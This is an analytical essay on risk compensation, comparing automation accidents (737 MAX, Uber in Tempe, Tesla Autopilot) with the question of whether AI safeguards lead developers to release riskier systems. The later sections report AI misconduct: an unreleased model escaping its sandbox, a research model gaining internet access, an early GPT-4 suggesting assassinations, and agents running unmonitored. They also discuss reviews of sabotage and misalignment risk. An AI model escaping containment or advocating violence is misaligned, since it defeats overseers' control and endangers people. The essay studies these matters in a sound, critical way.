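In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, a safeguard pushed the planes towards the ground. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which made its nose tend to rise in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS, which automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wings were at too steep an angle. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two.

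On 29 October 2018, a badly calibrated sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta gave an angle reading about 21 degrees too high, and MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The captain repeatedly countered it but then handed control to the first officer, who countered it less strongly. The plane crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, another false sensor reading triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and 157 people died.

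The Lion Air pilots did not know that MCAS existed, because Boeing had left it out of their manual. They could have stopped it by turning off the electric motor that moves the tail, a standard response to a similar fault. But they first had to recognise the problem while dealing with false speed and altitude warnings and a shaking control column. The Ethiopian pilots knew about MCAS from a bulletin Boeing issued after the first crash, and they did turn the motor off, but by then they were flying too fast to move the tail by hand. When they turned the motor back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

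Boeing assumed in its safety assessment that pilots would respond to an MCAS fault correctly and quickly. US guidance allowed it to assume a reaction within four seconds. In 2020, a US House committee revealed that one of Boeing's test pilots had needed more than ten seconds in a simulator and had described the result as catastrophic. MCAS took about nine seconds to complete a full nose-down movement. The NTSB found that Boeing's simulator tests had left out the other warnings that a faulty sensor would set off, so the test pilots had an easier task than the Lion Air crew.

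Boeing had commercial reasons to treat MCAS as a minor change, since airlines wanted a plane that their pilots could fly without new simulator training. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what AI developers can learn from past disasters, argues that business pressure led Boeing to suppress many safety activities. Boeing told regulators that a similar system had already worked well on a military tanker. But the MAX version differed in important ways, and Boeing didn't tell pilots about the differences.

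Some commentators blamed the pilots. William Langewiesche, a journalist and former pilot, argued in 2019 that better airmen would have saved both Boeing 737 MAX planes. The Indonesian investigators named nine contributing factors, including Boeing's assumptions, the design of the flight-control software MCAS, poor maintenance and the crew's handling of the emergency. The Ethiopian investigators blamed MCAS, but the US and French investigation agencies, the NTSB and BEA, objected that the Ethiopian investigators had paid too little attention to the crew's actions.

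Boeing bore most of the consequences. Regulators grounded the MAX worldwide for well over a year, and in 2021 the company agreed to pay $2.5 billion, mostly in compensation to airlines, to settle a criminal charge of deceiving them. A judge dismissed the charge in November 2025 after Boeing and the government reached a further agreement. Prosecutors brought only one individual to trial, a Boeing technical pilot who had dealt with the regulator about training, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

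### Uber's test car in Tempe

In 2018, Uber was testing its self-driving system on public roads in modified Volvos, with an operator behind the wheel. On the night of 18 March, one of these cars killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk.

NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last six seconds. The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her first as a vehicle, then alternately as a vehicle and an unknown object, and later briefly as a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. It detected an imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before impact.

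The car then delayed braking for a second. Uber had programmed this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily, and it relied on the operator to respond to real emergencies. But the operator got no alert when the delay began. An alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. Even then, the car was set to slow down only gradually, because Uber had programmed it to brake hard only if that would prevent the crash entirely.

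The Volvo came with its own emergency brake, which Uber switched off whenever its software was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes weren't designed to prioritize one command over another when they conflicted. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's path with its brake on, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. The car avoided her in 17 of them and slowed to under 10 mph in the other three.

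The operator was also not watching the road. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, including about five of the last six seconds. The street was lit and nothing blocked her view. Had she been watching, she could probably have seen Herzberg clearly from 3.9 seconds before impact, when the car came out of a bend. Highway engineers commonly allow 2.5 seconds for a driver to notice a hazard and react, so she would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. Volvo's emergency brake activated at the same point in the simulations and usually slowed the car enough for Herzberg to get across. The operator therefore had a good chance of preventing the death by watching the road and braking as hard as Volvo's system did.

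But Uber had made several decisions that made safety depend on her attention. It trained operators to watch for people crossing away from crosswalks, but its software did not account for them. Until autumn 2017, each car carried a second person, who recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to the driver. It told the NTSB that a new tablet had simplified the recording, and that having one person per car let it run more test cars.

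A camera in the car was filming her, so Uber could have discovered her inattention. Unlike the employer in Holmstrom's model, Uber could see how hard its operators tried, but it rarely checked. It usually reviewed the recordings only after someone reported a problem. Even so, these reviews led it to discipline 18 operators for using their phones between April 2017 and February 2018. The operator in the crash had completed the same route 73 times and had received an award for her performance.

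The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective supervision of operators, and failure to guard against their complacency as contributing factors. It also named Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the collision "the last link of a long chain" of Uber's decisions, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019). In IndustryWeek's *Uber Self-Driving Car Unit’s Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB* (2019), he described the operator's behaviour as a symptom of "a deeper problem", the company's poor safety culture.

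Elish notes that within days of the crash, Tempe's police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the operator might face charges. In 2019, a prosecutor found no basis for charging the company. But the operator was charged with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Uber reportedly settled a lawsuit with Herzberg's family, according to FreightWaves' *Uber's "inadequate safety culture" contributed to fatal crash*.

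Bainbridge's argument only partly excuses the operator. It explains why people stop paying attention after many uneventful trips, and the NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. But she had put her phone in place before setting off, and the show was playing before she reached a public road. That is closer to a decision not to watch the road than to a gradual loss of attention. Uber should have expected some of its operators to make that decision, since it had already caught others on their phones.

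### A jury divides the fault

In April 2019, a Tesla using the company's Autopilot system ran through a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked car. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured Dillon Angulo. The driver had dropped his phone and was reaching for it. His foot was on the accelerator, which stopped Autopilot from braking.

Tesla argued that the driver was entirely to blame. The victims' lawyers replied that Tesla had exaggerated what Autopilot could do and let people use it on roads it was not designed for. On 1 August 2025, a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the fault to the driver and 33% to Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla owed about $43 million, and ordered Tesla to pay another $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla asked the judge to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, but she upheld it in February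 2026.

The punitive damages raised what Tesla owed from a third of the loss to almost twice the loss. A company that expects to pay only a third has too little reason to prevent such crashes, like the company in the earlier example that declined to buy a test environment. If companies expected verdicts like this one regularly, having a driver to blame would give them little protection. But this outcome required a successful lawsuit, and most drivers and victims settle or never sue.

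### Elish's argument against the record

| Accident | What the operator lacked | Whose failures the official findings include | Who faced legal consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | The valve's position and the water level in the core | Operators, managers, manufacturer, regulator | The plant's owner |
| Air France 447 | Airspeed for up to a minute; training for the situation | Crew, airline, manufacturer | Air France and Airbus, both appealing |
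| Boeing 737 MAX | In the first crash, any knowledge of MCAS | Boeing, regulator, maintenance, crew | Boeing; one employee, acquitted |
| Uber in Tempe | A timely alarm; a working emergency brake | Operator, Uber, pedestrian, state of Arizona | The operator; Uber reportedly settled |
| Tesla in Key Largo | Automatic braking while he pressed the accelerator | Driver 67%, Tesla 33% (jury) | Tesla; the driver settled |

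Elish is right about early public reactions. She expected moral crumple zones to form mainly just after a highly publicised accident, and news coverage of Three Mile Island, Air France 447 and Tempe soon focused on the people at the controls. Headlines reached far more readers than the official reports did. She cites the Therac-25 overdoses as a contrast, because the public learned about them only after months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer.

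The official findings fit her argument less well. Investigators found failures in design or management in every case they examined, and in most of the cases the heaviest legal penalties fell on companies. Tempe is the clear exception, because only the operator received a criminal sentence, even though the NTSB had described at length how her employer's decisions contributed. But she had more control than most of the others in the table, since she needed only to look up and brake. A moral crumple zone requires limited control as well as blame, so Tempe is a weak example of one, even though it is the best example of one-sided punishment.

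There is also little sign of the protection that Elish suggests technology gets when operators are blamed. She herself writes that Three Mile Island profoundly shaped the American nuclear industry. Regulators grounded the 737 MAX, and Uber stopped testing in Arizona and sold its self-driving division in 2020. Air France 447 fits her argument better, because the A330 kept flying and analysts quoted by Insurance Journal did not expect the conviction to change regulators' views of the crash. But nobody can observe whether the technology would have fared even worse if the operators had taken none of the blame.

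One objection to Elish is that she sometimes treats limited control as almost no control. The pilots of Air France 447 had a flyable plane, and its stall warning sounded repeatedly. She acknowledges that they had enough information to react, but argues that the system had left them poorly prepared to use it. Kroll and colleagues go further and recommend assuming that operators generally act in good faith and make the best judgments they can with the information they have. That is a sensible starting point for an engineer trying to prevent the next accident, but it doesn't fit an operator who streams television when she is supposed to be watching the road.

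Near misses complicate the comparison because they can strengthen the case against both the pilots and the companies. Before Air France 447, other crews had lost their airspeed readings to ice and landed safely. On the Lion Air plane's previous flight, another crew had the same MCAS fault and stopped it by turning off the tail motor, with a third pilot in the cockpit to help. These flights suggest that a crew could cope with the faults, but they also gave the companies a warning.

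Elish presents her cases as illustrations and does not claim to measure how often operators take unfair blame. Famous accidents couldn't show that. Writers on automation may choose them because the blame was controversial, which would make unfair blame look more common than it is. But if a company fires an operator after a small accident and nobody objects, the case never becomes famous, and the problem looks rarer. A better test would take a random sample of accidents, have specialists judge how much control each operator had, and compare those judgments with who lost their job or had to pay.

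### Which organisations took more risk

The Uber case shows risk compensation most clearly. Because Uber relied on an operator to handle emergencies, it ran the car without Volvo's automatic emergency braking and suppressed its own system's braking. It then removed the second person from each car and ran more cars. Suppose a second person would have prevented half of the accidents that a driver alone would not. Removing that person doubles the accidents per mile, and if the same staff can then drive twice as many miles, total accidents quadruple. Bruce Landsberg, the vice chairman of the NTSB, accused Uber of the same complacency as its operator, because it had removed the second person when everything seemed to be going well.

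At Boeing and Airbus, the assumption that pilots would cope affected how reliable parts had to be. Aviation rules classify a failure by its likely consequences. A "major" failure makes the crew's work harder, while a "hazardous" one can leave them unable to do it reliably. Designers must generally show that a hazardous failure happens no more than about once in 10 million flight hours, but a major one may happen once in 100,000. Assuming that pilots will cope can therefore move a failure from hazardous to major, which allows the part to fail 100 times as often.

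Assuming that pilots will recover from a failure can greatly understate the risk of a crash. If a major failure happens once in 100,000 hours and pilots recover from 999 in every 1,000, it causes one crash in 100 million hours. If they recover from only nine in ten, it causes one crash in a million. Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", which helped it justify using a single sensor. The Paris appeal court found that Airbus had wrongly kept Pitot failures in the same category. It held that a "hazardous" rating would have allowed the authorities to ground the aircraft.

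The evidence of risk compensation is weaker for the other two cases. The Kemeny commission concluded that years without serious harm to the public had turned a belief in nuclear safety into a conviction. This probably made managers and regulators less careful, but their confidence may have come from the good record rather than from any particular safeguard. Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on unsuitable roads while relying on them to supervise it, which resembles Uber's approach. But the verdict doesn't establish that Tesla would have restricted Autopilot if it couldn't rely on drivers.

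These accidents also bear on the insurance effect, because the companies later took precautions they had left out. Boeing made MCAS compare both sensors and limited how far it could push the nose down. Within nine months of the Tempe crash, Uber had solved the radar interference, left the Volvo's automatic emergency braking on, stopped suppressing its own system's braking, and put a second person back in each car. It also cut its maximum test speed from 45 to 25 mph. The precautions were clearly feasible, but none of the investigations found that a company had skipped them because it expected an operator to take the blame. Haste, cost and overconfidence could explain the same decisions.

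## Whether AI developers release stronger systems because safeguards exist

Several AI developers publish rules on which safeguards must be in place before they release a powerful system. If they follow those rules, a safeguard that passes its tests can lead to a release that would not otherwise have happened. The rules are more direct evidence of reliance on safeguards than investigators had in Uber's case, where they had to infer from engineering decisions how far the company relied on its operators.

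### What the claim requires

If a developer released a system because a safeguard existed, then without that safeguard it would have released a weaker system, released the system later or withheld it. Releasing a system with a safeguard doesn't establish this. The developer might have released the same system without any safeguard, in which case the safeguard only reduces harm, or it might have waited a month and used a different one.

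Even if the claim is true, the safeguard may still reduce total harm. Let $h$ be the probability that the developer would hold the system back if the safeguard didn't exist, and let $d$ be the share of harm that the safeguard prevents. If an unprotected release would cause expected harm $r$, then expected harm is $(1-h)r$ without the safeguard and $(1-d)r$ with it. The safeguard increases expected harm only if

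$$h>d$$

Suppose an unprotected release has a 10% chance of causing a serious accident, a safeguard prevents 60% of such accidents, and the developer will always release once the safeguard exists. If the developer had a 30% chance of holding back without the safeguard, adding it cuts the chance of an accident from 7% to 4%. If that chance was 90%, adding the safeguard raises the chance of an accident from 1% to 4%. An imperfect safeguard is therefore most likely to increase risk when the developer would have been most careful without it.

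Rivals can reverse this result. Suppose that whenever the careful developer holds back, its customers switch to a rival's system with a 5% chance of causing an accident. The chance of an accident without the safeguard is then 5.5%, so the careful developer's release slightly lowers the overall risk.

### The dangerous valley

*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023), a paper for governments and foundations that fund alignment work, contains the best-known version of the argument. It defines alignment as how closely an AI system acts as its developer intended. A badly aligned system is so likely to cause a disaster that even a selfish developer won't release it, and a very well aligned one is safe enough for everyone. Systems between these extremes are in what the paper calls the "dangerous valley", where release is worth the risk to the developer but not to society.

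Suppose releasing a system earns its developer $10 billion and brings society, including the developer, $20 billion. A disaster would cost the developer $50 billion and society $1,000 billion.

| Chance of disaster | Developer's expected gain from release | Society's expected gain from release | Does the developer release it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −$5 billion | −$280 billion | No |
| 10% | $5 billion | −$80 billion | Yes |
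| 1% | $9.5 billion | $10 billion | Yes |

The developer releases the system once the chance of disaster falls below 20%, but society gains from the release only if the chance is below 2%. Alignment work that cuts the chance from 30% to 10% and then stops therefore leads to a release that leaves society $80 billion worse off on average than if nobody had done the work. The two thresholds differ because other people bear most of the loss, so this is moral hazard as well as risk compensation. In Trammell's model, by contrast, safety work can lower the chance of survival even when the developer bears the whole loss.

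Guest and colleagues suggest remedies that follow from this difference. A regulator that licensed releases could refuse any system with more than a 2% chance of disaster. Developers could also agree to give away part of any enormous profits, which would make risky releases less attractive. If the developer in the example had to give up half of its $10 billion, it would wait until the chance of disaster fell below 10%. This would narrow the valley but not eliminate it.

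The same reasoning applies to a developer's decision, before release, whether to start or continue training a system that might be dangerous. It also applies to regulators, who may permit a system because its alignment has improved, and to the public, who may stop objecting to it for the same reason.

The example assumes that the developer knows the risk. Guest and colleagues treat mistaken confidence as a separate problem. They discuss Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved alarmingly after its release in 2023, although existing techniques could apparently have made it better behaved. They argue that the world may have been better off because Microsoft didn't use those techniques, since the chatbot did little harm and alerted many people to alignment problems that the techniques might not solve in stronger systems. That argument depends heavily on the harm having been small, which nobody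 could have counted on beforehand.

They list the valley third among four ways alignment work could backfire, ordered roughly by how much harm they expect from each. They don't claim to have measured any of the four, and they remain confident that alignment work is very beneficial overall if funders take precautions.

### Human feedback and the first popular chatbots

The usual historical example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give more of the kind they prefer. The technique can teach a model both to refuse dangerous requests and to summarise a document well, so its value as a safeguard is hard to separate from its value in improving the product.

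Guest and colleagues describe an early version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained to be as helpful as possible but had not yet trained to be harmless. When Nathan Labenz, an outside tester, posed as a radical who wanted to slow AI progress, the model suggested assassinating leaders in the field and named some. Guest and colleagues note that nobody thinks OpenAI ever meant to release that version.

The public release of GPT-4 therefore depended on some kind of safeguard, but not necessarily on training with human feedback. OpenAI might have relied on filters instead, or sold access only to customers it had vetted, as it did with GPT-3 before it began selling models trained with human feedback. Human feedback probably led OpenAI to release its models sooner and more widely. Even a company with no interest in catastrophic risk would have held back a chatbot that recommends assassinations, simply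 for fear of embarrassment.

A release can also speed up later ones. Human feedback made GPT-4 more useful, so people were more willing to pay for it, and OpenAI could spend the money on training later models. After ChatGPT appeared, Google's parent company, Alphabet, reportedly declared a "code red" and shifted its attention towards AI products. These effects come from the models' usefulness, so they would have occurred even if human feedback had done nothing for safety.

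Some safety researchers have had the same worry about their own work. *Representation Engineering*, a 2023 paper on reading and controlling a model's internal states, listed lower concern about AI and faster racing to develop it among the possible side effects of its methods. The paper gives no evidence that either effect occurred.

### Rules that make release depend on safeguards

The clearest documentary evidence is in developers' own rules. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI will not deploy a model that reaches the lower one, "High", until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. If a model reaches the upper one, "Critical", OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, even if it does not plan to release the model. OpenAI's 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company's practices fit new laws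 in California and the EU, calls the *Preparedness Framework* the foundation of OpenAI's approach.

Other developers have made similar promises. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, compares them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It finds commitments to halt development if a worrying capability emerges before the measures to contain it are ready.

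Taken literally, such a rule means that $h$ is 1 for any model above the threshold, because the developer will certainly hold the model back without an adequate safeguard. The arithmetic above then implies that any imperfect safeguard adds some risk compared with no release. This is not a criticism of the rule, since a developer that released the same model with no safeguard would create much more risk, even though safeguards would not have caused the release.

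In practice, $h$ is probably less than 1. At OpenAI, a group of senior staff recommends which safeguards a model needs, the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. The people who judge whether a risk is "sufficiently minimized" therefore work for the company that wants to release the model. Developers can also change the thresholds. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists updated thresholds for AI that automates AI research and AI that helps develop new biological and chemical weapons.

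Rules that require stronger safeguards for more capable models have sometimes changed what a developer did. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protection against misuse than its earlier models had, because it could no longer rule out that the model would give serious help to someone making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its policy at the time required that protection for any model capable of giving such help. This is good evidence that the rule led to more safeguards. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic would have held the model back without them, because the safeguards were ready and the company didn't have to make that choice.

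The rules seem to have had less effect on models that developers use themselves. In October 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reported a warning from Alan Chan and Sam Manning, two researchers who had written a paper with leading staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, that in many cases "internal safeguards have not been deployed". Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report, lists mistakes the report disclosed, including a case in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions.

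If developers use powerful models internally without safeguards, then the safeguards can't be the reason they use them, and adding safeguards there should simply reduce harm. Anthropic considers its own use of a misaligned model more likely to cause a catastrophe than its customers' use. On that view, risk compensation is most plausible in customers' use, where the danger from misalignment is smaller. Internal use may be changing, however. Anthropic's report describes a review before it deploys a model internally, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, requires one review before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before release.

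### What reviewers made of Anthropic's evidence

A risk report sets out a developer's argument that its models are safe enough to use. Anthropic published its first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, in October 2025. In it, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. They described the report as practice for obligations that might later arise under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its equivalent of OpenAI's framework.

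The pilot report covered models that Anthropic had already deployed that summer, so it can't have been a condition of their release. But according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that its conclusion also applied to future models within a specified scope. Such an argument makes later releases easier, because the developer doesn't have to build a new one from scratch for each model. Whether that is good depends on how narrowly the developer defines the scope.

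METR reviewed two more of Anthropic's reports in the first half of 2026. The first was a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic let METR (2026) read an unredacted version and other materials. The second was about the risk that the same model or a weaker one would lead to catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) judged in May that this second report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR also expected Anthropic to revise the public version, so the review seems to have improved the document.

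Anthropic's August 2026 report was much more detailed. On misalignment, Anthropic first argued that its models were unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly. It then argued that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely and that its safeguards would probably stop most of the harm from other kinds. METR responded in October with *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public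 evidence suggested.

If the models were safe mainly because they couldn't do much damage, Anthropic could have used them at low risk of catastrophe without most of its safeguards, so those safeguards can't have persuaded it to take a large risk. But this reassurance will stop holding as models become more capable, and Anthropic itself warns in its report that dangerous capabilities might change suddenly as models grow. A developer that credited its safeguards for its good record could then rely on them much more than the evidence justifies. The designers of Boeing's MCAS made a comparable mistake when they relied on the record of a similar system in a tanker aircraft.

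In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. METR published the review on 5 November, nearly four months later. A review that takes this long can correct a developer's reasoning for the next model, but it can't prevent the release of the current one.

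The October review was also limited because Jurkovic and colleagues based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review. There is no sign that Anthropic abused this right, since it redacted nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But readers can't tell what the reviewers would have written if Anthropic hadn't had that right.

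### A check that lets agents run longer

Anthropic says that one of its safeguards increases use. It writes that replacing approval prompts with its automated check lets agents work longer without interruption, which makes models built for long tasks, such as Claude Opus 5, "more practical to leave running for hours". The self-driving company Nuro leaves research agents running overnight under the check and looks at their finished work in the morning.

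This adds to the use of a model already released, but it also makes a stronger model more valuable. A customer who has to answer a prompt every few minutes gains little from an agent that can work all night. The check removes those interruptions, which gives Anthropic more reason to build and sell such agents.

The added risk is probably much smaller than the benefit. In Anthropic's experiment, human testers let 86.4% of dangerous commands through, and the automated check let 11% through. A customer who switched from human review to the automated check would have to run nearly eight times as many equally dangerous commands before harm returned to its old level. A 25% increase in code changes is far smaller than that, but code changes are a poor measure of exposure. An agent that runs overnight may issue far more commands for each change it submits, and its owner may give it wider permissions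 so that it doesn't get stuck.

Some customers would also have taken the risk anyway. The payroll company Gusto adopted the automated check because constant prompts were pushing its engineers to turn off permission checks altogether. Those engineers would otherwise have had no check at all, so $h$ was close to zero.

### Why more use may be no objection

The most common reply is that safeguards are meant to make use possible. Brakes let people drive at 60 miles an hour, and few people object, because a country where all cars moved at walking pace would be safer but worse. OpenAI's rule likewise allows a system to be released because it has a safeguard, and if the safeguard is good enough, the public gets a useful system at an acceptable risk.

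This reply holds when society gains from the release (the bottom row of the table above), but not when the developer gains and everyone else loses (the middle row). Knowing that a safeguard enabled a release isn't enough to tell which row it belongs in. That depends on how much risk remains and who bears it. The developer usually has the best information about how much risk remains, and has an interest in the answer to who bears it.

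Another reply is that safeguards won't lead developers to release stronger systems if safety concerns weren't holding them back. When Trammell set out his model, he thought that safety concerns were hardly constraining developers, because even the most advanced systems were neither very capable nor very dangerous. He expected this to change once developers could build systems with enormous benefits but also large risks.

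Safety research can also make developers more cautious by revealing dangers they didn't know about. One critic of Trammell's argument noted that much technical safety work helps people agree on how large the risks are. This is especially useful when several companies could each release a dangerous system, because the least worried of them is otherwise likely to release first. Reassuring results can also lead to a release, but that is a problem only if the results are wrong. A developer that relaxes because it has installed a safeguard that doesn't work is making a similar mistake.

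### When better techniques make developers safer

A model described by Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, helps to sort out these replies. In it, a developer choosing safeguards trades safety against usefulness and will give up only so much usefulness. Someone who wants more safety can either invent techniques that provide more of it for the same loss of usefulness or persuade the developer to give up more.

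Shlegeris describes two situations in which the model works. In the first, the developer is reasonable but rushed, and wants the safest system it can manage under the pressure it faces. In the second, the developer cares less about safety than the people urging it to be safer, but will make concessions to them if these aren't too burdensome. Employees who might resign can often get such concessions, and because they know the company well, they can ask for the safeguards that do the most good relative to the burden on the company.

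Whether a better safety technique makes a system safer depends on what the developer holds fixed. Suppose a developer gives up 10% of a system's usefulness for safeguards that remove 20% of the risk, and researchers then find a technique that removes 50% of the risk for the same loss of usefulness. If the developer is willing to give up a fixed amount of usefulness, it still gives up 10% and now removes half the risk. If it is aiming for a fixed level of risk, it still removes only 20% of the risk but gives up just 4% of the system's usefulness, assuming that the risk removed is proportional to the usefulness given up. The whole improvement then goes into making the product more useful.

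The fixed budget fits the second situation, where a concession requires a set sacrifice. A reasonable developer in a hurry probably falls between the two situations, because it values both safety and usefulness and will want more of each when safety requires less sacrifice. Usefulness can also reduce risk directly, for example if a careful developer's system helps people defend themselves against a reckless developer's system.

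Shlegeris's model does not hold when pressure comes from people who judge safety differently from the developer, such as regulators, the public or badly informed staff. The developer then has a reason to choose whatever satisfies them, and may pick a technique that is easier to demand or show off over one that does more for safety. Guest and colleagues call the extreme form of this "safety-washing", where a developer does safety work mainly for appearance. Shlegeris thinks such cases may be more important than the ones his model describes. The dangerous valley is also hardest to avoid in these cases, because a safeguard can satisfy people who would have objected to a release without making the release much safer.

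### OpenAI's pauses

In 2026, OpenAI twice stopped some of its most advanced work for safety reasons. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, attributed this to a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and to preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the pause came after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox and that the company had moved resources towards safety. OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for success, for two weeks.

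A research model then gained limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing reinforcement learning to improve safety.

These pauses are the best evidence that developers will hold back when they are worried enough. OpenAI has said that its pause hurt its competitive position, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The pauses also suggest that OpenAI's framework has some effect, since it requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the Critical threshold.

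But the pauses also weaken one of the replies above. Compensation requires restraint, and developers who pause for safety are showing it. OpenAI then did roughly what the claim predicts. It improved its containment and monitoring and restarted training, this time without live access to the internet. In its August announcement, OpenAI said readers could see how new safeguards were "guiding the pace of model development". The safeguards therefore probably helped OpenAI resume when it did.

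It is unclear how much the new safeguards helped. Each pause lasted two weeks or less, and a company under competitive pressure might have restarted a few weeks later regardless of its safeguards. If so, the new safeguards brought the restart forward by weeks and made all later training safer, which looks like a good trade-off. GPT-6.2 Astra is now one of the strongest models available to the public. Safeguards may have made its release possible, or further tests may have shown that it was less dangerous than OpenAI had feared.

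OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) argues that developers should have to document their safety arguments before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning. OpenAI aspires to make these arguments "safety cases", the structured, evidence-based arguments about risk used in aviation and nuclear power. It has also proposed that all developers show adequate safeguards before crossing each of a series of agreed capability thresholds. A shared rule would reduce the competitive disadvantage of holding back alone. But it would also make safeguards the condition for the whole industry to advance, so if the standard were too easy to meet, every developer would move on to more capable systems without adequate safeguards.

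### Data that could answer the question

Safety frameworks and risk reports can't settle whether safeguards lead to riskier releases, because they don't record what the developer would have done without the safeguards. A framework contains a promise about what the developer would do in that case, but the developer benefits from being believed. If the safeguards are always ready in time, nobody finds out whether it would have kept the promise. A risk report explains why the developer considers a model safe enough, but the developer would probably have written a similar report whether it released the model because of the safeguards or had already decided to release it.

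The arguments in these reports are also hard to check. Cotra points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control, and that companies don't make standardised claims that an outsider could clearly verify or refute. A model may also do well on the tests only because training taught it to.

More access helps reviewers but doesn't necessarily help their readers. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic shared extensive private data and then redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it meant the redactions to remove information that could speed up other developers. That concern is legitimate, and it means that publishing evidence about risk could itself add to the race. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several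 plausible interpretations, so full publication would not have settled the argument.

Better evidence would come from decisions recorded in advance. Before testing a safeguard, a developer could write down what it will release if the safeguard passes and if it fails, and give both plans to an auditor. The difference between the plans is the safeguard's effect on what the developer releases. If the safeguard failed, the auditor could check whether the developer followed its plan. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about Anthropic's risk, so an auditor could presumably report whether a company had kept to its plan without revealing secrets.

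How a developer responds when a safeguard fails after release would also be evidence. If it learns that the safeguard is much weaker than it believed and leaves the model in use unchanged, the safeguard probably did not persuade it to release the model. Withdrawing the model or restricting access would mean that the safeguard probably did matter. Records of how often OpenAI's leadership rejected its safety group's recommendations would show how firm the company's conditions are. But each company releases only a few major models a year, so any comparison would involve very few cases.

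Customers' behaviour is easier to measure, and Anthropic may already have the data. On 14 August 2026, the automated check became the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, while large business customers still had to turn it on. Anthropic could compare how the number of commands agents ran, the permissions they were given and the resulting harm changed in each group over the following weeks. That would be a much better test than the 25% figure, which comes from comparing customers who chose the check with customers who didn't. If agents on the default plans began to run for longer with wider permissions, Anthropic could work out how much of the check's benefit was offset by the extra risks customers took.

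## What the law asks of the person who oversees

AI developers can change their own safety rules but not the law, and a growing number of laws require a person to oversee AI. Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa already have fairly general requirements of this kind, according to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025). The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is more specific.

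### The duties in the EU AI Act

The Act requires human oversight only for "high-risk" systems. These are mainly systems that affect people's rights, such as those used in hiring, education, policing and asylum cases, and systems that keep a product such as a lift safe. The European Commission expected 5 to 15% of AI systems on the EU market to qualify, according to *Automation Bias in the AI Act*. An agent that writes ordinary software normally belongs to neither group, so these rules don't cover the engineer who approves its commands.

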